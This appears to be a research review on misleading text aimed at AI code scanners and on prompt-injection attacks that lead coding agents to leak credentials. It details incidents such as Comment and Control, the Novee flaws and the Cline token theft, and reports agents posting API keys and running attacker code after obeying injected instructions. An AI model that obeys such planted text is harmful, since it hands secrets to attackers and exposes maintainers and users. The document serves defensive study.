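Dropping part of the text is more dangerous, because the model may receive only harmless material and correctly call it benign while the malware is in the part it never received. To prevent this, the scanner has to record how much of the code the model read and report a partial scan as incomplete, whatever the model concluded.

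Socket described the package as a test, which suggests that its author wanted to learn which scanners would react and how. If so, the package may be better evidence that someone was preparing attacks, or that a researcher was studying scanners, than that an attack had succeeded.

### What incident reports can and cannot show

These cases show that attackers now write text for AI scanners. A string that no program uses, or a comment full of fake system instructions, has no plausible purpose in malware except to influence a model. The reports also show that the practice has spread from one obscure npm package to a campaign that hit established research software. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes Amazon's warning that attackers are "beginning to probe AI-based code systems". Outside packages, Cloudflare has found misleading comments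 in scripts for Workers, its service for running customers' code.

It is harder to tell how many attackers are doing this. A worm copies its files automatically, so dozens of infected packages may reflect one person's decision to add a comment. Not every package in the Hades count had the comment, since the version of langchain-core-mcp that Socket analysed did not include _index.js, the file that contains it. News coverage can also make the practice look more common, because several outlets repeated the findings of Socket or StepSecurity without examining new samples.

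We can't tell from these reports how often the text worked, because they come from companies that caught the packages. Suppose they report ten packages containing text aimed at AI scanners. If no others exist, the text failed every time, but if another ninety got past every scanner, it worked nine times out of ten.

Socket illustrates its report with its own AI scanner's analysis of the malicious langchain-core-mcp package. The scanner detected the malware, but that package did not contain the comment, so the result does not show whether the scanner can withstand it. StepSecurity warns that some scanners "can be coerced" into a false clean verdict, but it reports no test in which this happened. Koi, Socket and StepSecurity all sell protection against malicious packages, which gives them a reason both to look for these attacks and to stress the danger.

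Nakibly and Babo counted the harmless items as well as the attacks in their search of GitHub, so they could estimate how rare the attacks were. A scanner's operator could do something similar by taking packages that researchers later confirmed as malicious and looking up the verdicts the scanner gave when the packages first appeared. The operator could then rescan the missed packages several times with and without the misleading text to find which misses the text caused.

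## Do deceptive comments make scanners miss problems?

Deceptive comments can make scanners miss problems, but in most tests, comments that weren't tailored to a particular scanner have had little effect. Researchers have measured much larger drops in detection when the code is very long, when a false claim appears in the scanner's instructions or a tool's output, or when someone adapts the text to one scanner. Unlike incident reports, experiments can show these effects because researchers can count the misses caused.

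### A test on 100 short programs

Thornton wrote 100 small programs (50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java), most of them between 15 and 60 lines long. Each contains one known vulnerability that static analysis can find, such as an SQL injection or a hardcoded password.

Each program had several versions with identical code but different comments. One version had no comments, and others had accurate warnings about the flaw, neutral comments, or false descriptions of the code. The comments in the adversarial version included a claim that a security review had approved the code and a request that the model not report the flaw. For 30 of the programs, Thornton also wrote three kinds of more elaborate false comments.

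Five commercial models read all the versions under up to three sets of instructions. Three open-source models read only the versions with no comments and those with adversarial comments. The tests totaled 9,366 evaluations, of which 417 failed, mostly because Perplexity's service was unstable.

With a standard request to look for vulnerabilities, the adversarial comments changed the detection rate by at most about five points in either direction:

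| Model | No comments | Adversarial comments | Induced misses | New detections | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.219 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.000 |
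| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 0.832 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.458 |

A new detection is a flaw that the model missed without comments and found with them. The eight models together had 48 induced misses and 53 new detections, so the comments did not consistently improve or worsen detection. The open-source models changed their answers more often, but they also missed between 28% and 47% of the flaws without comments. Choosing one of them would lose an operator far more detections than the comments did for any model.

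### Could chance explain the largest drop?

Perplexity Sonar Pro had the largest drop in detection rate. It gave valid answers to both versions of 75 programs. It found five flaws only without the adversarial comments and two only with them, so its detection rate on these programs fell by (5 − 2)/75, or 4 percentage points.

Thornton used McNemar's exact test to check whether chance could explain such a result. The test excludes the 68 programs where the outcome stayed the same and uses only the seven where it changed. If the comments had no effect, each of these seven would be equally likely to be an induced miss or a new detection.

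Seven coin tosses can come out in 2⁷ = 128 ways. Exactly five heads occur in 21 of them, six heads in 7, and seven heads in 1, which makes 29 ways to get at least five. A split could be just as uneven in the other direction, so the test doubles that number:

p = 2 × (21 + 7 + 1) / 128 = 58/128 ≈ 0.453

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 45% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, and the p-values for all eight models were well above that.

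The comments may still have affected Sonar Pro. A simple approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in detection rate from a rise of about 3 points to a fall of about 11. Thornton treats a fall of five points as the smallest that would matter in practice, but the test could easily fail to detect a fall of that size. If the comments caused five misses and no new detections across 100 programs, p would be 2/32, or 0.063, which is not significant. The evidence against a sizeable effect is much stronger for Claude Opus 4.6, which changed its answer on only one program.

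Comments that misdescribed the code without asking the scanner to do anything are a closer test of deception alone. In all five commercial models, detection was 1 to 4 points lower with these comments than with no comments. Each drop is small enough to be chance, and the five together are weaker evidence than they would be if the models had read different programs. A small real effect is still possible.

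### What the short programs leave open

The scoring could have hidden some misses caused by the comments. Thornton counted a flaw as detected if the model's answer contained any keyword from a list for that flaw, and argues that errors cancel out because the same list applied to every version of the code. They may not cancel out completely, because the published example of an adversarial comment names the flaw while denying it. A model that repeated this denial could get credit for a detection, an error that can't occur in the version without comments.

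An audit of 74 answers found this kind of echo in one of the 14 answers to the more elaborate comments. The audit gives no echo rate for the adversarial comments in the table.

The single runs matter most for one Java program with a flaw in a multi-step permission check. Three commercial models missed this flaw when they read the adversarial comments, more models than for any other program, but it isn't clear how often they would miss it without the comments.

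Thornton added the elaborate comments only to the first 30 programs in the set, which included no Java and were easier. Without any comments, the commercial models found 98.0% of the flaws in those programs and 90.5% in the other 70. This difference accounts for most of the 2 to 11 point improvement in detection that the elaborate comments seemed to produce. Thirty programs are also too few to rule out that the comments modestly reduce detection.

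Short programs also make a false comment easy to check, because the code that contradicts it is usually a few lines away rather than in another file. The test included no safe programs, so it cannot show whether comments changed the number of false alarms.

### Cloudflare's test on malicious scripts

In March 2026 Cloudforce One, Cloudflare's threat intelligence team, found scripts on the company's Workers service with comments written for AI reviewers. One script contained thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, that all described the code as harmless. The team found that script while investigating a surge of scripts that used Workers to run VPNs and proxies.

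The team then tested whether such notices work. In a preliminary experiment with snippets of about 1,500 words, the notices mostly made the cheaper models more suspicious (Cloudflare's *Threat report*, 2026). The main experiment used 100 complete scripts that Cloudflare had already blocked as malicious or abusive. Of these, 52 were for phishing, 35 were for proxies or tunnelling, and the rest hosted files or abused streaming.

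The researchers inserted between 1 and 1,000 comments at random places in each script and asked seven models for a verdict, making 18,400 calls in all. Cloudflare does not name the models, but calls three of them "frontier" and the other four, which are faster and cheaper, "non-frontier".

These figures are slightly inconsistent. Seven models reading 23 versions of 100 scripts would need 16,100 calls, while eight would need exactly 18,400. Cloudflare also reports 789 verdicts on the original scripts, more than the 700 that seven models could give in one run. It may have left a model out of its tables or repeated some calls.

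On average, the models detected 67.3% of the original scripts. Detection fell to 53.3% when the added comments made up less than 1% of the file, and rose to between 98% and 99% when comments made up more than a quarter. Cloudflare concludes that a small proportion of comments can mislead a model, but a large proportion exposes the attack.

### How much of that drop came from the comments?

The drop to 53.3% is not good evidence that comments hid the malware, because the groups being compared contain different mixtures of files. If each comment is 200 characters long, three comments make up more than 1% of a 50 KB script, but a 3 MB script needs about 150 to reach 1%. As comments are added, large scripts are therefore counted in the "under 1%" group many times, while small scripts soon drop out of it. The models missed most of the large scripts even with no comments added.

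Cloudflare's breakdown by file size allows a fairer comparison, because each row follows the same scripts:

| File size | Scripts | Detected with no added comments | With 1 comment | With 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
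| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Weighting each row by its number of scripts gives an overall detection rate of 66.8% with no added comments, 65.1% with one and 66.9% with 20. On average, adding one or 20 comments to the same scripts made almost no difference.

File size alone could explain the 53.3% detection rate. Without added comments, the models detected about 91% of the scripts under 3 MB and 17.6% of those over 3 MB. If large scripts made up 51% of the "under 1%" group, rather than their 33% share of the whole collection, the group's average would be 53.3% even if the comments had no effect. Cloudflare does not publish the share of large scripts in that group, but 51% is plausible because a large script can take more added comments before it leaves the group.

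The comments may still have some effect in the largest files, where detection fell by about 5 percentage points with 20 comments. But there are only 33 such files, so the drop amounts to fewer than two files per model. In the smallest files, 20 comments raised detection by about 5 percentage points.

The comments almost certainly misled one model, although this isn't visible in the averages. Non-frontier model 1 detected 90% of the original scripts but only 67% of the same scripts with 20 comments. If it gave a usable verdict on all 100 scripts, it missed at least 23 with comments that it had detected without them. The split most consistent with chance is 33 such misses and 10 new detections, and even that gives p ≈ 0.0006 in McNemar's test. The other six models' detection rates changed by between −5 and +10 percentage points.

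It is less clear how good that model was to begin with. It had by far the highest detection rate, even though it could read only 376 KB of code at a time and at least 46 of the scripts were larger than that. It may have found clear signs of abuse in the part it read, or it may have called almost everything malicious. Cloudflare tested no harmless scripts, so its results don't show which is true.

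File size also explains most of the 98% to 99% detection rate in files where comments took up more than a quarter of the content. Those files were mostly small, and the models detected about 96% of scripts under 500 KB even without added comments. But adding 1,000 comments to the same 100 scripts did raise detection by 7 to 26 percentage points in five of the seven models. The test included no harmless scripts, so it's impossible to know whether those models would also have flagged a harmless program with many repetitive comments.

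### Long inputs hide more than comments do

The difference in detection rates between small and large files is much bigger than any average effect of the comments. The models detected nearly all scripts under 500 KB but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 MB. Many of the large scripts included big software libraries with a few malicious lines among them.

One explanation is that the models never received the malicious lines. The largest context window held 2.8 MB, so no model could read a file over 3 MB in full, and the researchers had to shorten 47 of the scripts for at least some models. Cloudflare also reports that models missed malicious code that fit in the window, such as code that sent data through the messaging service Telegram. It gives no separate detection rate for those cases, so it isn't clear how many misses came from each cause.

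In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) provide better evidence that harmless code can distract a model. They planted 208 attacks in copies of ten real projects, mostly in Python, and confirmed each attack by running an exploit. Three review tools, all using Claude Haiku 4.5, then looked for the attacks.

Harmless code lowered detection mainly when the tools had to review it together with the attack. The tools detected between 56% and 67% of attacks when each attack was alone in a single pull request, but only 16% to 22% when they reviewed it together with 24 harmless pull requests. When 24 harmless pull requests came between parts of the attack and the tools reviewed each pull request separately, they detected 50% to 60%.

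Splitting the attack itself among several pull requests left detection unchanged or raised it by up to five points across six combinations of tool and model, perhaps because the tools had more than one chance to notice a problem. Wang and colleagues ran each test once and used another model to judge whether a review had identified the attack, so small differences mean little, but the drop to between 16% and 22% is too large and consistent to dismiss on those grounds.

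A model may also read the relevant lines but misjudge them. In one case, Wang and colleagues planted two changes that let a stolen login cookie keep working after a password reset. The model described both changes correctly but took them for a deliberate trade-off between security and convenience, and reported no problem.

### When comments lead to garbled answers

Some frontier models in Cloudflare's test returned garbled text or refused to answer when given 1,000 or more comments. Cloudflare does not report how many times this happened. It left malformed answers out of the figures on comment share, so the detection rate of almost 99% applies only to usable verdicts. A scanner could do well on that measure and still leave many scripts unclassified.

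Like a refusal, a garbled answer leads to a miss if the pipeline treats a missing verdict as a pass. Operators testing how well a scanner handles such comments should therefore count unusable answers separately instead of dropping them from the results.

### False claims in pull request descriptions

A pull request's description can make the same false claims as a comment. The test in *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative so far because it compares misleading text with a plain description of the same change.

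The researchers prepared pull requests to reintroduce 33 vulnerabilities that 20 real projects had fixed. Each project used either Claude Code or CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, and the researchers ran the same tool on a private copy of the project. When the pull request descriptions only listed the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 pull requests and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. The researchers traced CodeRabbit's three approvals to a bug in its software.

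They then added a fixed set of misleading statements to the descriptions, commit messages and comments, in 264 tests. The tool approved only one pull request that it had rejected with the plain description, and it rejected that one in all five repeat runs. The false claims sometimes backfired: Claude Code approved one change with a plain description, but rejected it when they added a claim that the change introduced a protection that the code in fact removed.

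The same researchers got much larger effects when they put the claim in the scanner's own instructions. They gave six models 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones, with five versions of the prompt, for 14,910 queries in total. One version was neutral, and another stated firmly that the file did not contain the type of vulnerability in question:

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral prompt | Vulnerable files flagged, told the code was safe | Patched files flagged, neutral prompt | Patched files flagged, told the code was safe |
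|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

The drop in detection ranged from about 7 points (not statistically significant) for Claude Opus 4.5 to almost 94 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures show how far a model may defer to its operator. But an outsider who opens a pull request can't normally write the scanner's instructions, and the same claim would probably have less effect in the pull request's description.

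The high detection rates under the neutral prompt are also misleading. GPT-4o-mini flagged 97% of both the vulnerable and the patched files, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart. For every model except Claude Opus 4.5, most of the correct flags under this prompt came with an explanation that described an unrelated issue. Some of the flags on patched files were justified, because the files contained other bugs.

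In all six models, the claim that the code was safe removed more flags from patched files than from vulnerable ones. It made the models less likely to flag either kind of file, but no worse at telling them apart.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, reached a similar conclusion with eight models. They kept the code fixed and changed the description of its author, the wording of the task or the verdict of an earlier scan. The average shift between reassuring and alarming versions was 18.4% for the author description, 33.2% for the task wording and 23.5% for the earlier verdict. Detections and false alarms rose and fell by nearly the same amount, and models that switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" often could not identify the flaw.

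If a study tested only vulnerable code, text that made a model less willing to flag anything would appear only to make it miss vulnerabilities.

The choice of model also makes a large difference. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,062 pull requests that would bring back old vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected most of them whatever the description claimed. Some weaker models rejected fewer than 35% when the description claimed that someone had already approved the change. Claims were less successful when the changed code plainly contradicted them, because a model could check them against that code alone.

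All 15 types of description in that test were misleading, so it compares false claims with each other rather than with a plain description. Melo and colleagues also kept only the pull requests that Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano had wrongly approved in a preliminary round, which partly explains those two models' low scores. The instructions did not mention security, and a scanner told to look for vulnerabilities might do better.

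### Why the studies disagree

Cloudflare asked the models whether a proxy script was abusive, which can depend on who runs it and why. A comment calling the script a private, legitimate project is therefore harder to disprove from the code than a comment about SQL injection in Thornton's test, which the model can check against the query itself. Even so, comments hardly mattered on average in Cloudflare's test, which is somewhat reassuring, though non-frontier model 1 is an exception.

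Code length affected the results more. Thornton's programs fit easily into any model's context window, and the commercial models found about nine in ten flaws. A third of Cloudflare's scripts were over 3 MB, so its lower detection rates do not mean that its comments were more persuasive.

The two studies may have used some of the same models, but Cloudflare did not name the ones it tested, so readers cannot check. Operators also cannot find out whether their own scanner uses non-frontier model 1.

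The apparent source of a claim may also matter. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) presented false statements as notes from a static analysis tool. They ran 16,572 tests across eleven model configurations, using pairs of real C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one patched. When a note falsely stated that the code contained a necessary safety check, detection was up to 19 points lower than with true notes about the same operations.

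DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell by 11 points in that test (p = 0.012), although it had risen by 4 points with Thornton's adversarial comments. It is reasonable to trust a tool more than a stranger's comment, which could explain the difference. But the code was also harder, and DeepSeek may have updated the model between the two studies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the source.

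Liu and Gao also tested the opposite error and found that notes falsely reporting a missing check in patched code never significantly reduced accuracy. A warning gives the model a reason to search for the check, which it often finds. An assurance that the code is safe gives it no such reason, and the models contradicted false assurances much less often than false warnings. Someone who wants a scanner to miss a problem will naturally claim that the code is safe, and the models were less likely to check such claims.

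### Fixed text and adapted text

The reassuring results for comments and pull request descriptions come from tests that used fixed text. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found in *ALIBI* that comments adapted to a particular detector misled it far more often than a simple fixed comment did. Alexopoulos and colleagues found the same difference with pull request text.

A low rate of induced misses in a test like Thornton's therefore shows how a scanner handles comments written without knowledge of that scanner. The result probably applies to a worm that copies one comment into dozens of packages. It is a poor guide to how the scanner would handle an attacker who targets one project and can find out which scanner it uses, as anyone can when a public repository includes its review settings.

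## How can a scan leak environment variables and other secrets?

A scan can leak a secret if misleading text gets the agent to find a password, key or token and put it where the attacker can read it. This can happen only when the agent reads text that a stranger can write, has access to secrets, and has some way to send data out. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

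One of Willison's examples is GitHub's server for connecting agents to its service. An agent using it could read public issues, which an attacker may have written, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed the private data. Companies have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave, because they can't stop a model from reading text and the agent often needs the private data.

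The three conditions make a leak possible but not certain, because the model also has to follow the injected instructions. In mid-2025 Willison thought there was "a very good chance" that it would. Models may have improved since then. Most of the models in Nakibly and Babo's replay of hidden attacks never carried out the injected action. But an attacker can usually try more than once, and a single success may expose a key.

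A simple classifier with no tools can leak a password only if the password is in the code it is given.

### How secrets reach a CI job

CI pipelines often meet all three conditions. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, maintainers write workflow files that describe the jobs to run and the events that start them, such as a new pull request or a comment. Each job runs on a machine called a runner.

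Maintainers store passwords and keys in the project's settings, and a workflow passes the ones it needs to a job. According to GitHub's documentation, the workflow usually passes them as an input to a particular step or as an environment variable. Programs normally pass their environment variables to any program they start. If a scanning agent gets its model key as an environment variable and then runs a command, the command may receive the key too.

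A scanner in a pipeline has a GITHUB_TOKEN as well as its model key. GitHub creates this token for each job so that the job can read the repository or post comments. The token works only in that repository and expires when the job ends, so a thief has to use it quickly. A model key normally works until someone revokes it, and the project pays for whatever the thief does with it.

An attacker can often get secrets out through the output a scanner normally produces. A pull request reviewer has to post its findings in a comment, and in a public repository anyone can read it. Job logs can also expose secrets. GitHub hides secrets that a job prints to its log, but GitHub's *Compromised runners* warns that this "is not a true security boundary", because an attacker can disguise a secret so that the filter doesn't recognise it. Blocking connections to unfamiliar websites doesn't prevent either leak,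 because the comment and the log are both on GitHub, which the job has to contact.

### When outsiders can start a job that has secrets

Whether a GitHub workflow can use the project's secrets depends mainly on the event that started it. Outside contributors usually propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository.

| What starts the job | Who can cause it in a public repository | Can the workflow use the project's secrets? |
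|---|---|---|
| A pull request from a fork (`pull_request`) | Anyone with an account | No, it gets only a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN |
| A pull request from a branch of the same repository | People with write access | Yes |
| A pull request, in a workflow that uses `pull_request_target` | Anyone with an account | Yes |
| A new issue or a comment | Usually anyone with an account | Yes |
| An update from Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies | Dependabot | Only secrets stored separately for Dependabot |
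| A push to the main branch, or a schedule | Maintainers, or the clock | Yes |

The rule in the first row protects many projects by default. GitHub applies it because a pull request from a fork can change the workflow file. Without the rule, an outsider could write a job that prints every secret. In private repositories, an administrator can choose to send secrets to workflows that start from forks, according to RunsOn, which sells software for running these jobs.

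By default, an AI scanner that gets its model key from the project's secrets can't run on a pull request from a fork, even though projects most need to scan changes from strangers. Maintainers can get around this with `pull_request_target`, which uses the workflow file from the project's own repository and makes the secrets available.

If a job using that option downloads the proposed code and runs any of it, the outsider's code can use the job's full privileges. GitHub (2026) calls this the root cause of several supply-chain attacks. On June 18, 2026, GitHub released a new version of its standard tool for downloading code in a job, which blocks the common forms of this mistake by default. The change makes it harder to run an outsider's code by accident, but a model in the job can still read the title and description the outsider wrote, and a scanning agent that follows an instruction there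 may run a command itself.

Issues and comments don't require this kind of workaround. Many projects use an agent to sort new issues, so any stranger who opens an issue can start a job with access to secrets.

### Comment and Control

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (April 2026), by the security researcher Aonan Guan, showed that text on GitHub could make three widely used agents reveal their credentials. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped test two of the agents. The name is a pun on "command and control", the term for servers that attackers use to direct malware. The attack needs no such server because GitHub carries both the instructions and the stolen data.

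| Agent | Who could write the text | What the agent could reach | Where the secret came out | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Anyone who could open a pull request | Anthropic API key, GITHUB_TOKEN | A comment on the pull request, and the job log | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Anyone who could open or comment on an issue | Gemini API key | A public comment on the issue | $1,337 |
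| GitHub Copilot Agent | Anyone who could open an issue, if a maintainer then assigned it to Copilot | Four credentials, including GitHub and Copilot tokens | A file in a pull request | $500 |

Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review is the only one of the three whose main purpose is to find vulnerabilities. It copied the pull request's title straight into the prompt, put no limit on the tools the agent could use, and passed the agent all the job's environment variables. In Guan's test repository, Claude followed an instruction in the title and included the credentials in its report as though they were a security finding. The software then posted the report as usual.

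Guan points out that GitHub withholds secrets from forks by default, so an outsider could have used this attack only against projects that had chosen to provide them, for example through `pull_request_target`. Someone with write access could have attacked the other projects, but they can often get the secrets without prompt injection.

Anthropic received the report in October 2025, rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10 and paid the bounty in November, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. It then blocked the one command the demonstration relied on and added a warning to its documentation. Anthropic told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan considers the fix too narrow because other commands can reveal the same information. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable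 to Prompt Injection* adds that Guan did not retry the full attack after the change.

Gemini CLI Action handles routine work on a repository, including replying to issues. The researchers used an issue and comments on it to override Google's safety instructions, and the agent published its own API key in a reply. Google responded by adding more instructions to the prompt. Guan told SecurityWeek that this left the underlying risk in place because the agent still had the same tools.

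Copilot Agent proposes code to resolve issues assigned to it. The attack needed a maintainer to assign the issue, but the maintainer was unlikely to notice the instructions because they were in a hidden HTML comment. GitHub filtered the agent's environment variables, searched its changes for secrets and restricted its network access, but the attack got past all of these safeguards.

GitHub at first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the case after Guan used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub paid the bounty in March 2026, called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict access further.

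When Guan published the findings, none of the three companies had issued a public advisory or assigned a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Tools that warn users about vulnerable versions rely on these entries. Guan told Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that some users were still pinned to a vulnerable version. Pinned versions don't update automatically, so these users keep the flaw until they learn that they have a reason to update.

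### What carries over to code comments and dependencies

In all three demonstrations, the injected instructions were in the text of a pull request or an issue, not in source code. Guan did not test whether the same agents would follow an instruction in a code comment or a package.

An agent that holds a key and can post a comment meets two of the three conditions for a leak, because it has a secret and a way to send it out. This is true whether the text that misled it was in a title or on line 400 of a source file.

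An attack through source code is probably less reliable than one through the title, but nobody has measured by how much for these products. Anthropic's tool placed the title among the operator's own instructions, where a model could easily mistake it for one of them. Code usually arrives as a diff or as the contents of a file that the agent has opened, which gives the model more reason to treat it as material to examine. An agent may also never open the file that contains the injected text.

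Dependencies are more dangerous because GitHub grants access to secrets based on what started the job, regardless of who wrote the text the agent reads. If a project runs an AI scan of its dependencies every night, the job starts on the maintainers' schedule, so the workflow can use the project's secrets even though the agent reads files by hundreds of strangers. The restriction on forks doesn't apply, because no stranger had to open a pull request.

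An agent that scans a Dependabot pull request has less to leak because its job gets a read-only token and no ordinary secrets. But once a maintainer merges the update, later jobs on the main branch have their normal access.

### The flaws presented in August 2026

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the security company Novee presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee found the flaws in the companies' own repositories, which used the default settings. This is stronger evidence than a test in a repository the researchers set up themselves, because it shows that the agents' own makers had left real pipelines exposed.

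Two of the flaws have CVEs, and both were public well before the conference. The one in Claude Code is CVE-2026-54316. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates the advisory to June 17, and the official record followed on June 23. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) dates Google's advisory for the other, CVE-2026-12537, to April 24, two months before that flaw had an official record.

CVE-2026-54316 is a vulnerability that let attackers get secrets out of Claude Code. The agent can fetch web pages, and Anthropic had allowed it to contact all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, without asking the user. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) explains that an attacker who got text into the agent's context could direct it to request files from the attacker's own pages there. Hugging Face counts such requests as downloads, and the attacker could use the counts as a covert channel for files, environment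 variables or command output. An operator's own limits on the agent's tools did not prevent this.

Version 2.1.163 fixed the flaw, which had affected versions since 0.2.54. Its severity score is 6.0 out of 10 (medium), partly because an attacker first needs a successful prompt injection. Underhill describes a more serious attack, in which a GitHub issue led Claude Code to run the attacker's code and leak GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic issued several patches while Novee was reporting its findings, but the CVE covers only the Hugging Face channel, so someone who read that entry alone would underestimate what Novee had demonstrated.

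Gemini CLI can run inside a sandbox, and CVE-2026-12537 was a flaw in the program that starts the sandbox. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes how a malicious configuration file could make that program run an attacker's commands on the runner itself, before the sandbox was in place. Gemini CLI uses this file to set environment variables. As with the Git flaws, better training of the model would not have helped, because the attack did not depend on fooling a model.

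Google rated this flaw 10.0, the highest possible score, and fixed it in version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and version 0.1.22 of the GitHub action. It also changed which folders the tool trusts when no one is there to approve them, even though this would break some existing workflows. *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a score of 7.8 under an older version of the scale.

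OpenAI's Codex was vulnerable through an AGENTS.md file that the agent could change while it worked. If an attacker's text got into the file during one stage of a workflow, the agent in the next stage would read that text as project guidance. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and now documents the file as untrusted input. Novee warned that other organisations with similar workflows could still be vulnerable.

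The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation for either CVE. It made both assessments on the day the official record appeared, so they don't cover what attackers did after the conference drew attention to the flaws.

### Demonstrations with text in files

In the GhostCommit demonstration, files in a repository led coding agents to copy secrets into the code. This comes closest to a leak through source code, although the agents were not doing a security scan.

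AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes another demonstration, this one involving a security scan. The researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to test the security of a third-party library, and misleading text in the library's files led both tools to run an attacker's program. Both were in a mode where another AI system, instead of a person, approves most commands.

The institute demonstrated control of the machine and did not steal any secrets. An attacker with that control could easily steal them, though, because a program that the agent starts can usually read the same files and environment variables as the agent. Once the program is running, the attacker also no longer needs the model. A model that would refuse to post a password in a comment may still run what looks like an ordinary testing tool.

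Text outside the repository can have the same effect. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes an entry on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a web page that looked like a product integration guide. Gemini read the guide, collected credentials and code from the user's project, and sent them out by opening a malicious website. A scanning agent that looks up a dependency's documentation online could open a similar page.

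At least one real library has contained an instruction meant to cause harm through its users' coding agents. The maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, added text telling agents to delete the user's jqwik tests and code. The instruction did not involve secrets. According to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code detected it and stopped, but some other agents did not.

### Has anyone stolen secrets this way?

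At least one real theft, from Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name, appears to have started with a prompt injection. The injected text was in an issue title rather than in source code.

In December 2025, Cline set up a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands. The workflow's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues but not change the code, and it did not hold the tokens Cline used to publish its software.

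An attacker could still reach the publishing tokens indirectly. GitHub caches files that jobs can reuse to save time, and the issue workflow shared its cache with the job that prepared Cline's nightly releases. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that an attacker who got Claude to run code could tamper with the cache. The release job would later load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to those tokens.

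The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem to Cline on January 1, 2026, and got no answer. Khan published the details on February 9, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Cline also tried to replace its tokens but deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked. On February 17, someone used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent they had not asked for.

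Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that the attack on Cline began before Khan's post, rather than between the post and the end of Cline's cleanup. A public archive of GitHub activity still held a deleted issue from January 28, twelve days before the post, with an injected instruction in its title. The instruction closely matched one that Khan had tested in a separate, then-public copy of the project. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan said the tests never touched Cline's own repository.

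Bargury concludes with high confidence that the author of the issue stole the token. However, part of the chain is reconstructed, because the attacker's scripts are gone and Cline does not give a date for the theft. The evidence for a prompt injection is the recovered title, the timing, and this workflow's known route to the token that the thief later used.

The thief may not have wanted to do much harm. OpenClaw is not malware, and the same account had tested a repository that another company, New Relic, had set up for bug hunters. Bargury therefore thinks the thief was probably a bug hunter showing what was possible. But the thief could have put any program on the computers of people who installed Cline during those hours.

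Cline has since removed its AI issue workflows and stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials. It has also replaced its permanent npm token with credentials that exist only for a single release. On June 26, 2026, GitHub restricted cache access for projects generally. According to its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), jobs that outsiders can trigger could previously write to the main branch's cache, and many of them can now only read it.

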